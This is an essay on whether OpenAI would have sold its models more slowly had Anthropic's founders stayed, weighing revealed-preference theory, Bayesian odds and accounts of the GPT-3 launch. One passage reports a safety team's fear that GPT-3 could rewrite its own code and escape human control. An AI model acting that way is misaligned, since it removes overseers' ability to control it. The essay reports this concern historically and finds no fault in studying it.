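# What Anthropic's commercial record shows about how its founders would have run OpenAI

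## The founders, the two companies and the question

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes Claude, a family of AI models that businesses and individuals pay to use. One of its main rivals is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI before they started the company in early 2021, and several of them had led the work on GPT-3, the first model OpenAI sold. In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in the largest initial public offering in history, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

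Would OpenAI have sold its models more slowly if Anthropic's founders had stayed? The usual story of the split suggests so, but Anthropic's own sales are the most obvious reason to doubt it.

### Who the founders were

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, spent nearly five years at OpenAI and rose to vice president of research. When he left, OpenAI (2020) credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and setting its research direction alongside Ilya Sutskever, another senior researcher. His sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, was OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director, and Chris Olah worked there on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, according to *Anthropic*,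 a company profile by Guo, Ao and colleagues.

The rest of the group came from the research side. Tom Brown was first author of the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. Benjamin Mann was second author, and Dario Amodei was listed last, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Clark were also authors. Kaplan and McCandlish had led the paper on "scaling laws" that appeared a few months earlier and gave OpenAI much of its reason to build a model as large as GPT-3.

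Sources count the founders differently. Anthropic has seven official co-founders, but InterCapital, an investment site, leaves Mann off its list. Guo and colleagues include him, as does Lenny's Newsletter, which calls him a co-founder and one of the architects of GPT-3. Other OpenAI employees followed within months. The exact number matters little to the question of what OpenAI would have done, because "the founders" here means the group that left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to start Anthropic.

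Between them, Anthropic's founders ran or helped to run research, safety and policy at OpenAI, so they knew what GPT-3 could do before any customer did. But none of them ran the company, and other people led the product side. The blog post that launched OpenAI's first product is credited to Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder, none of whom went to Anthropic.

### Language models, scaling, APIs and release

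A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing. The model predicts the next word or part of a word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Nobody had written rules into it for translating or summarizing, but a user could get it to do either by typing a few examples for it to continue. ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

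Scaling means making models more capable by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled that he and his later co-founders measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They forecast that it would hold for models costing $100 million, $1 billion or even $10 billion. He counts the group among the first to recognize this, and says that OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed with them. The forecast was awkward for anyone wary of commerce, because if capability comes from computing power, a laboratory that wants to stay near the front needs more money than research grants and most donors can supply.

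An AI company can sell access to a model through an API (application programming interface). Customers pay to have their software send requests to the model and receive answers, while the model stays on the seller's computers. When OpenAI (2020) launched its API, which it described as "text in, text out", it gave three reasons for choosing this form over publishing the model for anyone to download. The income would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that only big companies could have run them anyway. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting a customer off, whereas nobody can recall a model that is already on other people's machines. OpenAI reviewed each proposed application before it went live, asking how open-ended the use was, who the end users were and what the developer planned to do about abuse.

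Releasing a model, which means giving people outside the company access to it, is therefore a separate decision from training it. A company can train a model and keep it internal, show it to a few dozen testers, sell it to approved customers or open it to everybody. If it provides access through an API, it can also withdraw that access later. OpenAI had already separated the two decisions with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November for fear of misuse. A year later the company was selling a much stronger model. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described this change in its first sentence.

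Anthropic's founders indisputably pushed hard to build GPT-3, and the company's critics often bring this up. But a person can want to train the largest model in the world and still want few people to use it for a while. Enthusiasm for scaling is only indirect evidence that the founders wanted wide use, because large models are expensive to train and revenue from users can help cover the cost.

### OpenAI's commercial path

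Commercialization includes charging for a model, building products, hiring a sales force, raising money and securing the computing capacity that selling requires. These are the main steps OpenAI took, and any claim that it would have commercialized more slowly under Anthropic's founders has to be measured against them.

- June 11, 2020: OpenAI opened the API, its first commercial product, to a limited group of testers, at first without charge.
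- September 22, 2020: it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its largest investor, for use in Microsoft's own products, as OpenAI (2020) announced.
- November 2021: it dropped the waiting list for the API, so that developers in supported countries could sign up directly.
- November 30, 2022: it put ChatGPT online as a free chatbot for the general public.
- February 1, 2023: it introduced a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month.
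- August 28, 2023: it began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for large organizations.
- Early 2026: it brought advertising to ChatGPT.

OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure on December 29, 2020. He and most of his later co-founders were still on the staff during the first two steps, so OpenAI sold GPT-3 while they were there, whatever they thought of selling it. The other five steps came after they had left. Any slowing by the founders would have had to come mainly in those later steps, above all in the release of ChatGPT, which turned a product for developers into one for everybody.

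The business they left behind was small but past the experimental stage. By March 2021, developers had more than 300 applications running on GPT-3, and the model was producing about 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI would still have had customers if it had not developed further after December 2020.

### From research company to stock market listing

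Anthropic began as a research company with nothing to sell. The departing group had told OpenAI that their new project would probably involve less product development and more research. When Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021, it called itself "an AI safety and research company" (Anthropic, 2021). Dario Amodei said then that he expected to focus on research "in the immediate term", though he also said that deploying the systems was part of the goal. The company described itself the same way when it raised a further $580 million in 2022. It opened Claude to the public in March 2023, through an API with limited access. By the end of September 2026 it had 5,300 employees, and it had taken in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of that year (Nolan, 2026). Its legal form still reflects its original purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must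 weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects against returns to shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), which US law requires before a public share sale, the seven co-founders would together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters after the listing, while a separate trust with no financial stake would have the power to elect a majority of the board.

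### The puzzle

In the popular account, the founders left because OpenAI was commercializing too fast. Guo and colleagues write that the trouble followed Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, and they quote Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought OpenAI's path had "become more corporate". Harvey (2026) writes in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put speed and market dominance first, while Amodei believed it was possible to scale fast and build safely at the same time.

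The founders then built a company whose sales grew faster than OpenAI's had at the same age. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) has the phrase "filled with contradictions" in its headline, which is understandable. To anyone who believes the founders left OpenAI over commerce, their later conduct looks like a change of mind, or like proof that commerce was never their objection.

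However, the sources give only loose support to the popular account that Amodei left OpenAI because it started selling too soon. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) attributes his exit to disagreements over how to develop AI safely, which is a different complaint. Amodei also gave safety as the reason at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that he and his colleagues felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking seriously the need to build the technology well. He did not say there that they had sold GPT-3 too early. Even in Harvey's version, Amodei favored speed, at least in training. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, drawing on an investigation by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports plenty of support for the safety explanation but also a struggle over power and recognition inside the company.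 People who left over safety, or over who was in charge, would not be contradicting themselves by going on to sell a great deal. Part of the puzzle may therefore come from the premise, which few people have checked, that the founders left because they objected to selling early.

The remaining question is a counterfactual, meaning it is about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. Here, it is about how OpenAI would have been run if Anthropic's founders had stayed. Amodei has described the years since the split as almost "a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. That description is fair enough for comparing the two companies, but the experiment doesn't include an OpenAI that the founders never left.

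There are three main answers. The slower hypothesis is that OpenAI, with the founders in place, would have released or sold its models significantly later than it did. ChatGPT might have appeared a year or two after November 2022, or the API might have stayed behind its waiting list. The same-path hypothesis is that OpenAI would have commercialized at about the same pace and in about the same way, because the founders wanted much the same thing or could not have stopped it. The different-terms hypothesis is that OpenAI would have sold at about the same pace but under different conditions. It might have turned away some customers or uses, required stronger safeguards before a launch, or kept advertising out of ChatGPT.

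Anthropic's revenue is some evidence against the slower hypothesis, but it does little to distinguish the other two, since both predict a large business. The facts that help tell those two apart are whom Anthropic sold to, what it refused to sell, and when it held a model back.

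## Inferring what people want from what their company did

Anyone who concludes from Anthropic's sales that its founders always wanted to sell is using revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they chose. Economists have used the method since 1938, and philosophers have criticized it for decades. Most of the faults they found also apply to the case of Anthropic, where one company's record is used to infer what its founders wanted at another company several years earlier.

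### Samuelson's definition

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea. Economists of his day explained what people bought by its utility, roughly the satisfaction it gave them, but nobody had a good way to measure it. Samuelson wanted to "start anew" (quoted from his paper in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006) and define preferences by choices alone, without mentioning anything in the chooser's mind.

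Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that a shopper reveals a preference for basket x over basket y if she buys x when y would have cost her no more. Samuelson added a test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that she not reveal the opposite preference on another day. If she does, an observer can't tell from her purchases which basket she prefers.

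The condition about cost matters because it guarantees that she could have had y. An economist who studies shoppers can usually check this, because prices and a shopper's budget determine her option set, the courses of action open to her at the time. But there is no price list for the options open to a company's founders.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how economists fit such rankings to the choices they have observed and then use them to predict choices in situations they have not observed. The argument that Anthropic's founders would have run OpenAI much as others did works the same way. It uses the founders' choices at Anthropic to predict what they would have done had they stayed at OpenAI.

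### What a choice leaves out

To infer what someone wants from what she does, an observer has to know what else she could have done and what she expected from each option. Suppose a woman drives to work every morning. If no bus runs from her street, her driving doesn't show that she prefers it to the bus. If the bus takes half an hour but she wrongly believes it takes two, she might drive every day even though she would prefer the actual bus ride.

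The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can say whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a dinner guest called Erna. When her host offers her the last apple in the bowl, she takes nothing, out of politeness. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. This breaks a standard rule of rational choice, that removing an option the chooser did not pick should leave her choice unchanged, even though Erna wanted an apple and wanted to be polite in both cases.

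People can also learn something from the options they are offered. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man would happily stay at a friend's house for tea, but he leaves in a hurry when the friend offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. He likes tea as much as before, but he has learned something about his friend. A company's options change in a similar way when a rival launches a product, even if the company has no wish to copy that product.

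The point about beliefs comes mainly from other critics. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that preferences determine choices only together with beliefs. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will be bad at predicting what she eats next. Defenders of revealed preference reply that choices are most of what economists can observe, and that every claim about the chooser's mind adds an inference that might be wrong. Beck answers that leaving out mental states makes an inference safer but of little use if the prediction depends on them.

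The founders' relevant beliefs concern money and risk. A researcher who would rather not sell a model may sell it anyway if he believes that the next one will cost a billion dollars and that only customers will pay for it. With another source of money, he might have waited. His choice reveals what he preferred all things considered, which the encyclopedia calls a total preference, but not his partial preferences, the competing desires he had to weigh.

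What the founders said about their reasons is also evidence of what they wanted. Beck counts people's own reports as evidence of this kind, though Samuelson's strictest followers would ignore them. Such reports deserve some suspicion when they come from executives with shares to sell, but a statement someone made before the outcome was known, or against his own interest, can be better evidence than a year of sales figures.

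A company's choices also come from several people, who may want different things. Economists had a similar problem with households. Demuynck and Hjertstrand recount that the traditional models treated a household as a single shopper, but real households often failed the tests that a single shopper should pass. Economists therefore turned to models in which household members have their own preferences and bargain over what to buy. If one of Anthropic's seven co-founders argued for going slower and lost, outsiders would see the same company as if everyone had agreed. At OpenAI, the founders would also have been bargaining with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft, so the same preferences could have led to quite different results.

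### The argument in five premises

With these gaps filled in, the inference from Anthropic's record to OpenAI's path has five premises:

1. Anthropic commercialized fast.
2. It did so by choice, and not merely because demand was high.
3. The choice reflects what the founders wanted, and not their competitive position.
4. They wanted the same things in 2020.
5. They would have had the power to act on those wants at OpenAI.

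Anthropic clearly commercialized fast, but its revenue is limited evidence that it chose to, because revenue also depends on customers. The founders could decide whether to offer Claude, at what price and to whom, but not whether businesses would want it. If demand is high, a company that opens an API may grow enormously without having planned to. It can still limit that growth by making customers wait, raising its prices or no longer buying computing capacity. Hiring 5,300 people also takes deliberate decisions, so premise 2 is probably mostly true, but the evidence for it lies in hiring, fundraising and launch dates more than in revenue.

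Sen's point about options applies to premise 3. When Anthropic opened Claude to customers, ChatGPT was already on the market. The decision to sell shows that Anthropic's founders preferred selling to falling behind a rival that was already selling. It is much weaker evidence of what they would have done with nobody ahead of them.

People's behavior can change without any change in what they want. Beck discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Anthropic began with a plan for more research and less product development, and it now sells a great deal. If the founders' wants changed, their later conduct is poor evidence of what they wanted in 2020. If only their circumstances changed, they wanted the same things in 2020, but a prediction about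 OpenAI has to start from OpenAI's circumstances. This second reading supports the same-path hypothesis more than it may seem to, because OpenAI needed money too.

The premise about power works differently from the other four. If the founders had stayed but could not have changed OpenAI's pace, OpenAI would have sold its models at about the same pace whatever the founders wanted, because the same people would still have set it. The comparison of outcomes below leaves aside the possibility that the founders wanted to go faster than OpenAI did.

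| What the founders wanted | They could have changed OpenAI's pace | They could not have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| To sell at about OpenAI's pace | Same path | Same path |
| To sell materially later | Slower | Same path |

Three of the four combinations lead to the same path, so that conclusion doesn't depend on all five premises. If the first four are true, then in 2020 the founders wanted to sell quickly, and the conclusion follows whether or not they had power. If they lacked power, it follows even if every claim about what they wanted is false. Someone who is sure that Altman would have overruled them doesn't need Anthropic's revenue as evidence for the conclusion.

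The slower hypothesis, by contrast, requires both that the founders wanted to wait and that they could have made OpenAI wait, so it can be unlikely even if each condition is fairly plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance they wanted to sell materially later and a 30% chance they could have made that happen if they wanted to. The chance of a slower OpenAI is then 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Even proof that they wanted to wait would raise it only to 30%.

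This doesn't establish the same-path hypothesis, because power comes in degrees. People who could not have delayed ChatGPT for a year might have managed two months, or an extra round of tests. The weakness in the argument from Anthropic's sales also doesn't show that the founders wanted to go slowly. If competition explains why they sold, their sales are little evidence either way about what they wanted in 2020, and answering that question requires other evidence.

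### What "slowing OpenAI" could mean

People who argue about whether the founders would have slowed OpenAI often have different things in mind. At least five quantities are involved:

- the date of the first sale;
- the date of a product for consumers;
- the testing time between finishing a model and releasing it;
- the pace of scaling;
- the range of uses that the company sells its models for.

Anthropic's founders still worked at OpenAI when it began selling, so the date of its first sale would have been the same if they had stayed. We can still infer something from that date about what they wanted or were able to prevent.

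Most people are probably thinking of ChatGPT, the consumer product. A founder who accepted sales to approved developers might well have objected to a chatbot open to everyone. Delaying ChatGPT by a year would count as slowing OpenAI on almost any definition, but a three-week delay would not.

Testing each model for longer delays its release but need not make releases less frequent. If a laboratory finishes a new model every year and tests each for six months instead of three, every release comes three months later, but the releases are still a year apart. Such a company could triple its sales every year while being the most careful tester in the industry, so rapid revenue growth is almost no evidence about how long a company tests its models.

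The pace of scaling concerns what the company trains, and the founders' enthusiasm for scaling is on record. Fast scaling can undermine the caution of a slow release, because a laboratory that does both builds up abilities the public hasn't seen, which makes the jump larger when it does release something. Fast scaling also costs money, so a founder who wanted bigger models sooner might have brought forward sales to businesses while opposing a consumer chatbot. Whether that founder "slowed" OpenAI would depend on whether the question was about the chatbot or about training and business sales.

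OpenAI could have restricted how customers used its models without changing any launch date, for example by rejecting more applications to use GPT-3. A founder who did that would fit the different-terms hypothesis. But if the restrictions had kept the general public out for a year or two, the result would be hard to distinguish from a slower OpenAI.

### How far a fact should move the odds

Some facts about Anthropic's conduct are much stronger evidence about these hypotheses than others, and there is a standard way to measure their strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states the principle that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Fast growth is what one would expect of people who wanted to sell, but one also has to ask how often people who would rather have waited would end up with a fast-growing company.

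The likelihood ratio puts the two together. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Bayes' theorem, the basic rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Even odds, 1 to 1, are a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 are 75%. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the evidence is.

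The two cases below use invented probabilities to show how the method works. Both start from even odds between the same-path and slower hypotheses and leave out the different-terms hypothesis.

This illustrative example assumes that the probability of Anthropic growing fast once ChatGPT had created a market is 0.9 if the same-path hypothesis is true and 0.7 if the slower hypothesis is true. The second figure is also high because founders who would rather have waited would still need money for research and would face a rival that was already selling. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3 in favor of the same path. Starting from even odds, fast growth therefore raises the probability of the same path from 50% to 56%.

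**Holding back a finished model with no rival on the market (illustrative).** Let the probability of this be only 0.5 under the slower hypothesis, since even cautious founders may need the income or want to see how people use the model. Let it be 0.1 under the same-path hypothesis, since people who are keen to sell rarely hold back a finished model, though they might if they lack computing capacity or the model isn't good enough. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5 in favor of the slower hypothesis, so even odds become 5 to 1 and the probability of a slower OpenAI rises from 50% to 83%.

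The size of a fact doesn't determine how strong it is as evidence of what people want. Anthropic's growth involved many billions of dollars and thousands of people, but it is weak evidence if it was likely to happen whatever the founders wanted. Anthropic also held back a model in 2022. A decision like that can involve a handful of people and leave almost nothing in the accounts, but that doesn't make it weak evidence.

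If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. Combining the two illustrative cases leaves the slower hypothesis at about 80%, slightly below where the second case alone put it. It would take more than six independent facts as weak as the growth to cancel one as strong as the restraint. Anthropic's revenues in successive years aren't independent facts, because a company that has found customers in one year is likely to keep them in the next, whatever its founders wanted in 2020.

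The 83% figure is too high in one respect. The 0.1 in the second case assumes that if OpenAI would have followed the same path, it would have been because the founders were keen to sell. But the founders might instead have wanted to wait and lacked the power to make OpenAI wait. In that case, they would be just as likely to hold back a model at their own company as founders who would have had that power. Suppose this possibility accounts for half of the probability of the same path. The chance of restraint under the same-path hypothesis is then halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.3. The ratio falls from 5 to about 1.7, and the probability of the slower hypothesis falls to 62.5%. Restraint at Anthropic can therefore be only modest evidence of what OpenAI would have done, even if it is good evidence of what the founders wanted.

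This result depends on the probabilities, and a critic can fairly argue that 0.7 is too high. Anthropic grew faster than almost any company on record. If reluctant founders would very seldom manage that, the growth is much stronger evidence for the same-path hypothesis. Replacing 0.7 with 0.3 makes the ratio 3 and raises the probability of that hypothesis to 75%. So the disagreement over what Anthropic's revenue shows is mostly about how fast people will sell when they would have preferred to start later.

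### The labs nobody discusses

We can't easily settle that number by looking at other AI companies, because the well-known ones are not a fair sample. A laboratory that refused to commercialize would probably have stayed too small to become well known. It could hardly have trained frontier models without customers' money, and without such models it would have attracted fewer researchers and less attention.

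Suppose ten groups of cautious researchers leave large laboratories to start their own. Eight refuse to sell anything, run short of money for large models and drop out of sight. The other two sell and become famous. Someone who knows only those two would conclude that cautious researchers start selling once they have their own company, although only two of the ten groups did. That person has learned more about how laboratories become famous than about what cautious researchers want.

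The same mistake can also lead someone to give Anthropic's growth too little weight. A person who uses famous laboratories to estimate how often reluctant founders grow fast will put the figure too high, since all the famous ones grew. If the true figure were 0.2, as for the ten imaginary groups, the ratio in the first worked case would be 4.5. Anthropic's growth would then no longer be weak evidence, because it would raise the probability of the same path from 50% to 82%.

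A figure nearer 0.7 seems to fit these founders slightly better. They had predicted that models would cost a billion dollars or more, and they wanted to keep working near the frontier. That gave them a strong reason to sell even if they would have preferred to start later. But Anthropic raised about $700 million before it opened Claude to the public, so it could afford to go without customers for a time.

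## What the founders wanted when GPT-3 was first sold

In early 2020 the people who would later start Anthropic had just built GPT-3, the strongest language model in the world, and OpenAI's leaders had to decide what to do with it. The future founders' arguments from those months are better evidence of what they wanted than anything they sold afterwards, because they had no ChatGPT to catch up with and no company of their own to defend. But most of the people who have described those arguments did so years later, and several had taken a side.

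### Amodei's denial

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from 2024, Amodei said it was "not true" that the group left OpenAI because they disliked commercialization. They had built the model that OpenAI sold, he said, and he had been involved in selling it. He also denied that the Microsoft deal drove them out, though he recalled a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. He said they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to bring very powerful AI into the world cautiously, honestly, and in a way that people could trust. A year earlier, Fortune (2023) had reported that he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model.

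Amodei's denial is weak evidence for any of the hypotheses, because he would probably have said something similar whichever is true. He could truthfully say that he had been involved in commercialization even if he had argued for keeping GPT-3 inside the company for another year and lost. A dispute about how to sell can also include when to sell. And by 2024 he ran a company that depended on selling Claude, so he had a good reason to deny ever having objected to selling. The denial still counts for something, because he made a specific claim about events that many former colleagues had witnessed.

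In March 2022, before Anthropic had anything to sell, Dario Amodei's sister Daniela said the group wanted to make a "focused kind of research bet" on reliable and interpretable systems, according to *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak's page of notes on the company. That is consistent with wanting to do less product work, but it isn't a complaint about selling.

### Train fast, release later

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes a debate at OpenAI after GPT-2 that Amodei left out of his account. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, which it later told a US government agency was to give people time to assess each version. A much stronger model would presumably be riskier. Hao reports that Amodei still wanted OpenAI to scale up its language model as fast as possible, but not release it immediately, and that Altman agreed.

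The idea was to gain lead time, a period in which nobody else had a comparable model and OpenAI could study its own without being rushed. A slightly larger GPT-2 would have gained very little lead time. Amodei also wanted a stronger model for research. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted one that people could give feedback to and have a meaningful conversation with about human values.

Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips at once in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. The V100 was then the most powerful chip available for this work. Before then, Hao writes, researchers considered a model large if it had been trained on a few dozen chips. Some colleagues doubted the plan would work, and others thought smaller steps would be more scientific and easier to predict. Amodei insisted, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him. Big Technology's *The Making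 of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that GPT-3 took 50 to 60 percent of OpenAI's computing power and cost tens of millions of dollars.

So Amodei argued for faster training and slower release. In *Gods and Demons*, a later chapter of the book, Hao sums up his view as speeding up AI development while throttling its adoption. If she is right, this is the most direct evidence for the slower hypothesis, because he held the view while at OpenAI, when no rival was ahead of him. But her summary comes in a passage about the ideological camps that formed in the years after the split, so it may describe his later views as much as those of 2020. "Not immediately" could also mean anything from three months to five years, and only a long delay would have affected ChatGPT much.

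OpenAI did hold GPT-3 back for a while. Shevlane's 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, quotes an OpenAI employee, under the pseudonym Cameron, who said that the model existed long before the paper about it came out. The staff delayed the paper because they were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI with the wide range of mental abilities that people have. When they published it in May 2020, they tried to make it boring. Cameron called it "a really big, dull paper". It was full of graphs and gave little prominence to examples of GPT-3's writing, and OpenAI published no blog post with it.

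Cameron said the delay was only months, which "doesn't really count", and that even this was difficult because another laboratory might have published first. His name is a pseudonym, and the thesis doesn't reveal whether he was one of Anthropic's founders. But several of the founders co-wrote the paper, so they at least put their names to an attempt to tell the world about GPT-3 without causing excitement.

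### How GPT-3 became a product

According to Cameron, the API began as an internal tool. Some researchers built it around January 2020 so that more of their colleagues could try OpenAI's larger models, because they had noticed that they learned more about a model when more people used it. Fairly soon, people in the company realized that it might be good enough to sell. OpenAI had its agreement with Microsoft and, as Cameron put it, a slight incentive to make some money. A product would also show Microsoft that OpenAI could make money.

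About five months passed between the internal tool and the launch in June. That was long enough if Amodei only wanted OpenAI to wait a few months, but far too short if he wanted it to wait for years.

Hao's *Empire of AI* has the most on who objected. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, OpenAI's safety group thought the API especially dangerous because GPT-3 was good at writing code, and they feared that such a model might rewrite its own code and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API anyway, and its leaders mostly overruled the group's later requests for tighter controls. The guide is a secondhand source, and it calls Amodei the head of safety when he was vice president of research, so its details need some care. It doesn't specify how long a delay the group wanted.

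Even without a specific number of months, we can infer something about what they wanted from their reason for objecting. They feared a model that rewrites its own code, and that fear would have applied just as much if OpenAI had given GPT-3 away. A few more weeks of testing would hardly have settled it. Anyone who took this fear seriously in 2020 would have wanted either a long wait or strict control over who used the model and what for.

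OpenAI said that, besides bringing in income, a commercial product would help it learn to deploy powerful AI safely. It expected this to be hard, and wanted to learn from real use of a weaker system before it had a stronger one. Someone who cares about safety can accept this argument, but it is a reason not to delay a release, because a company can't learn how customers misuse its models until it releases one.

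OpenAI also restricted the sale. The Next Web reported at the time that it began with a private test planned to last two months. The testers included the companies Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI said it was starting privately because it couldn't foresee all the consequences, and that it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots campaign. By September it had added more detailed rules. It considered an application especially open to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A developer could make such an application safer by having a person check the output, limiting its length or keeping it to one topic. By then OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access.

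A cautious person could have supported this arrangement. Shevlane argues that the API suited the aim of reducing risk, and it did keep the model from being distributed. Other people took four to seven months to reproduce GPT-2 and publish their copies, but nearly two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an open copy.

But the API also made GPT-3 famous. Shevlane found that worldwide Google searches for the model peaked in the week of July 19 to 25, 2020, when early users were posting demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working code. That was nearly two months after the dull paper came out. Selling the API required the attention that the researchers had tried to avoid. Hao's phrase about throttling adoption fits this conflict well, whoever in the company felt it most.

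### Pace, terms or honesty

Given these events, the founders may have left because they objected to how quickly OpenAI released its models, objected to the terms on which it sold them, or doubted its leaders' honesty. These reasons overlap, but they lead to different predictions about what OpenAI would have done if the founders had stayed.

If the founders objected to the pace, they would have kept pressing OpenAI to keep its models inside the company for longer, and they would have resisted a free public chatbot more than an API for approved developers. Hao's account of the scaling debate and the safety group's opposition to the launch both support this. But OpenAI kept the API behind a waiting list until November 2021, almost a year after Amodei left, so the founders could have slowed the opening of GPT-3 to all developers less than people might suppose.

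Keach Hagey's long account for the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima reprinted in 2026, gives little support to the idea that the pace of release caused the split. It includes quarrels over credit, promotions and staff reviews, but no fight over the date of the API, which is odd if the launch was the main grievance.

Hagey describes a memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. He divided AI companies into market companies, which hope to improve the world by building and selling products, and public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company. He wrote that the ideal mix would be 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

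The memo is the best single piece of evidence about Amodei's attitude to commerce, because he wrote it before Anthropic existed and before anyone knew how much money there would be in language models. Someone who objected to selling as such would not have allotted a quarter to the market, though the memo suggests he thought OpenAI had the balance wrong. It is unclear from the article what the percentages measure. If they refer to staff or spending, a company could follow his split exactly and still have enormous sales, provided its research gave it the best model. Amodei was also about to leave with colleagues who cared about safety, so he had some reason to make the contrast sharp.

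The memo reads more like an objection to the terms on which OpenAI sold its products than to the pace. This supports the different-terms hypothesis, that with Anthropic's founders in charge, OpenAI would have launched its products at about the same time but put more of its effort into research, refused more customers and imposed stricter rules on the rest. Amodei's own account also supports it, as does an episode from 2017 in which he objected to the choice of buyer. Brockman had suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. According to Hagey, Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

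Terms of access can delay products, however. SuperSummary mentions that GPT-3 generated sexual material involving children through the API for a startup called Latitude, and that OpenAI developed automated moderation in response. People who had been asking for tighter controls all along might have insisted that OpenAI build the moderation first. Latitude and every other customer with an open-ended product would then have had to wait, even if OpenAI had opened the API on the same day in June. ChatGPT was also very open-ended, so the same demand could have delayed it too.

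Amodei's most forceful complaint has been about honesty. He told Big Technology that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy and sincere, and that anyone who works for people who aren't is "just contributing to something bad". Hao reports that Amodei and others took similar concerns to members of OpenAI's board. They felt that Altman had treated the deployment of GPT-3 as settled, while letting those who disagreed believe they had a say until it was too late to change anything. They had the same complaint about the Microsoft deal.

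From the founders' distrust of Altman alone, we can infer almost nothing about when they would have launched products. Under a chief executive they trusted, they might have happily sold GPT-3 just as early. But people don't feel cheated of a say in a decision unless they wanted to influence it. So if Hao's account is right, some of the founders wanted GPT-3's deployment to go differently, and their complaint about honesty is partly a complaint about the deployment. The complaint doesn't show what they wanted instead.

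Near the end of 2020, according to Hagey, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay at OpenAI. Amodei replied that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. These were his terms for staying, and neither was about release dates, customers or safeguards. This seems to me the strongest evidence that pace was not his main concern. But someone who reports to the board can object to any launch he dislikes, so the first condition may have covered releases as well.

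Those conditions also mean that keeping the founders would have made OpenAI a different company, not just added a few researchers, because Brockman, who had helped launch the API, would have had to step aside.

All of the sources are open to doubt. Amodei has spoken mostly as the head of a rival company. Hao relies heavily on interviews, and an Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has publicly called her an unreliable source on the company. But that employee has a stake in Anthropic's reputation, and the complaint concerns Anthropic, not OpenAI, where the decisions about GPT-3 were made. Hao is also no admirer of the founders, and thinks Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in style but hardly at all in substance. This part of her account is more believable because she had little to gain from making Amodei look more cautious about release than he was.

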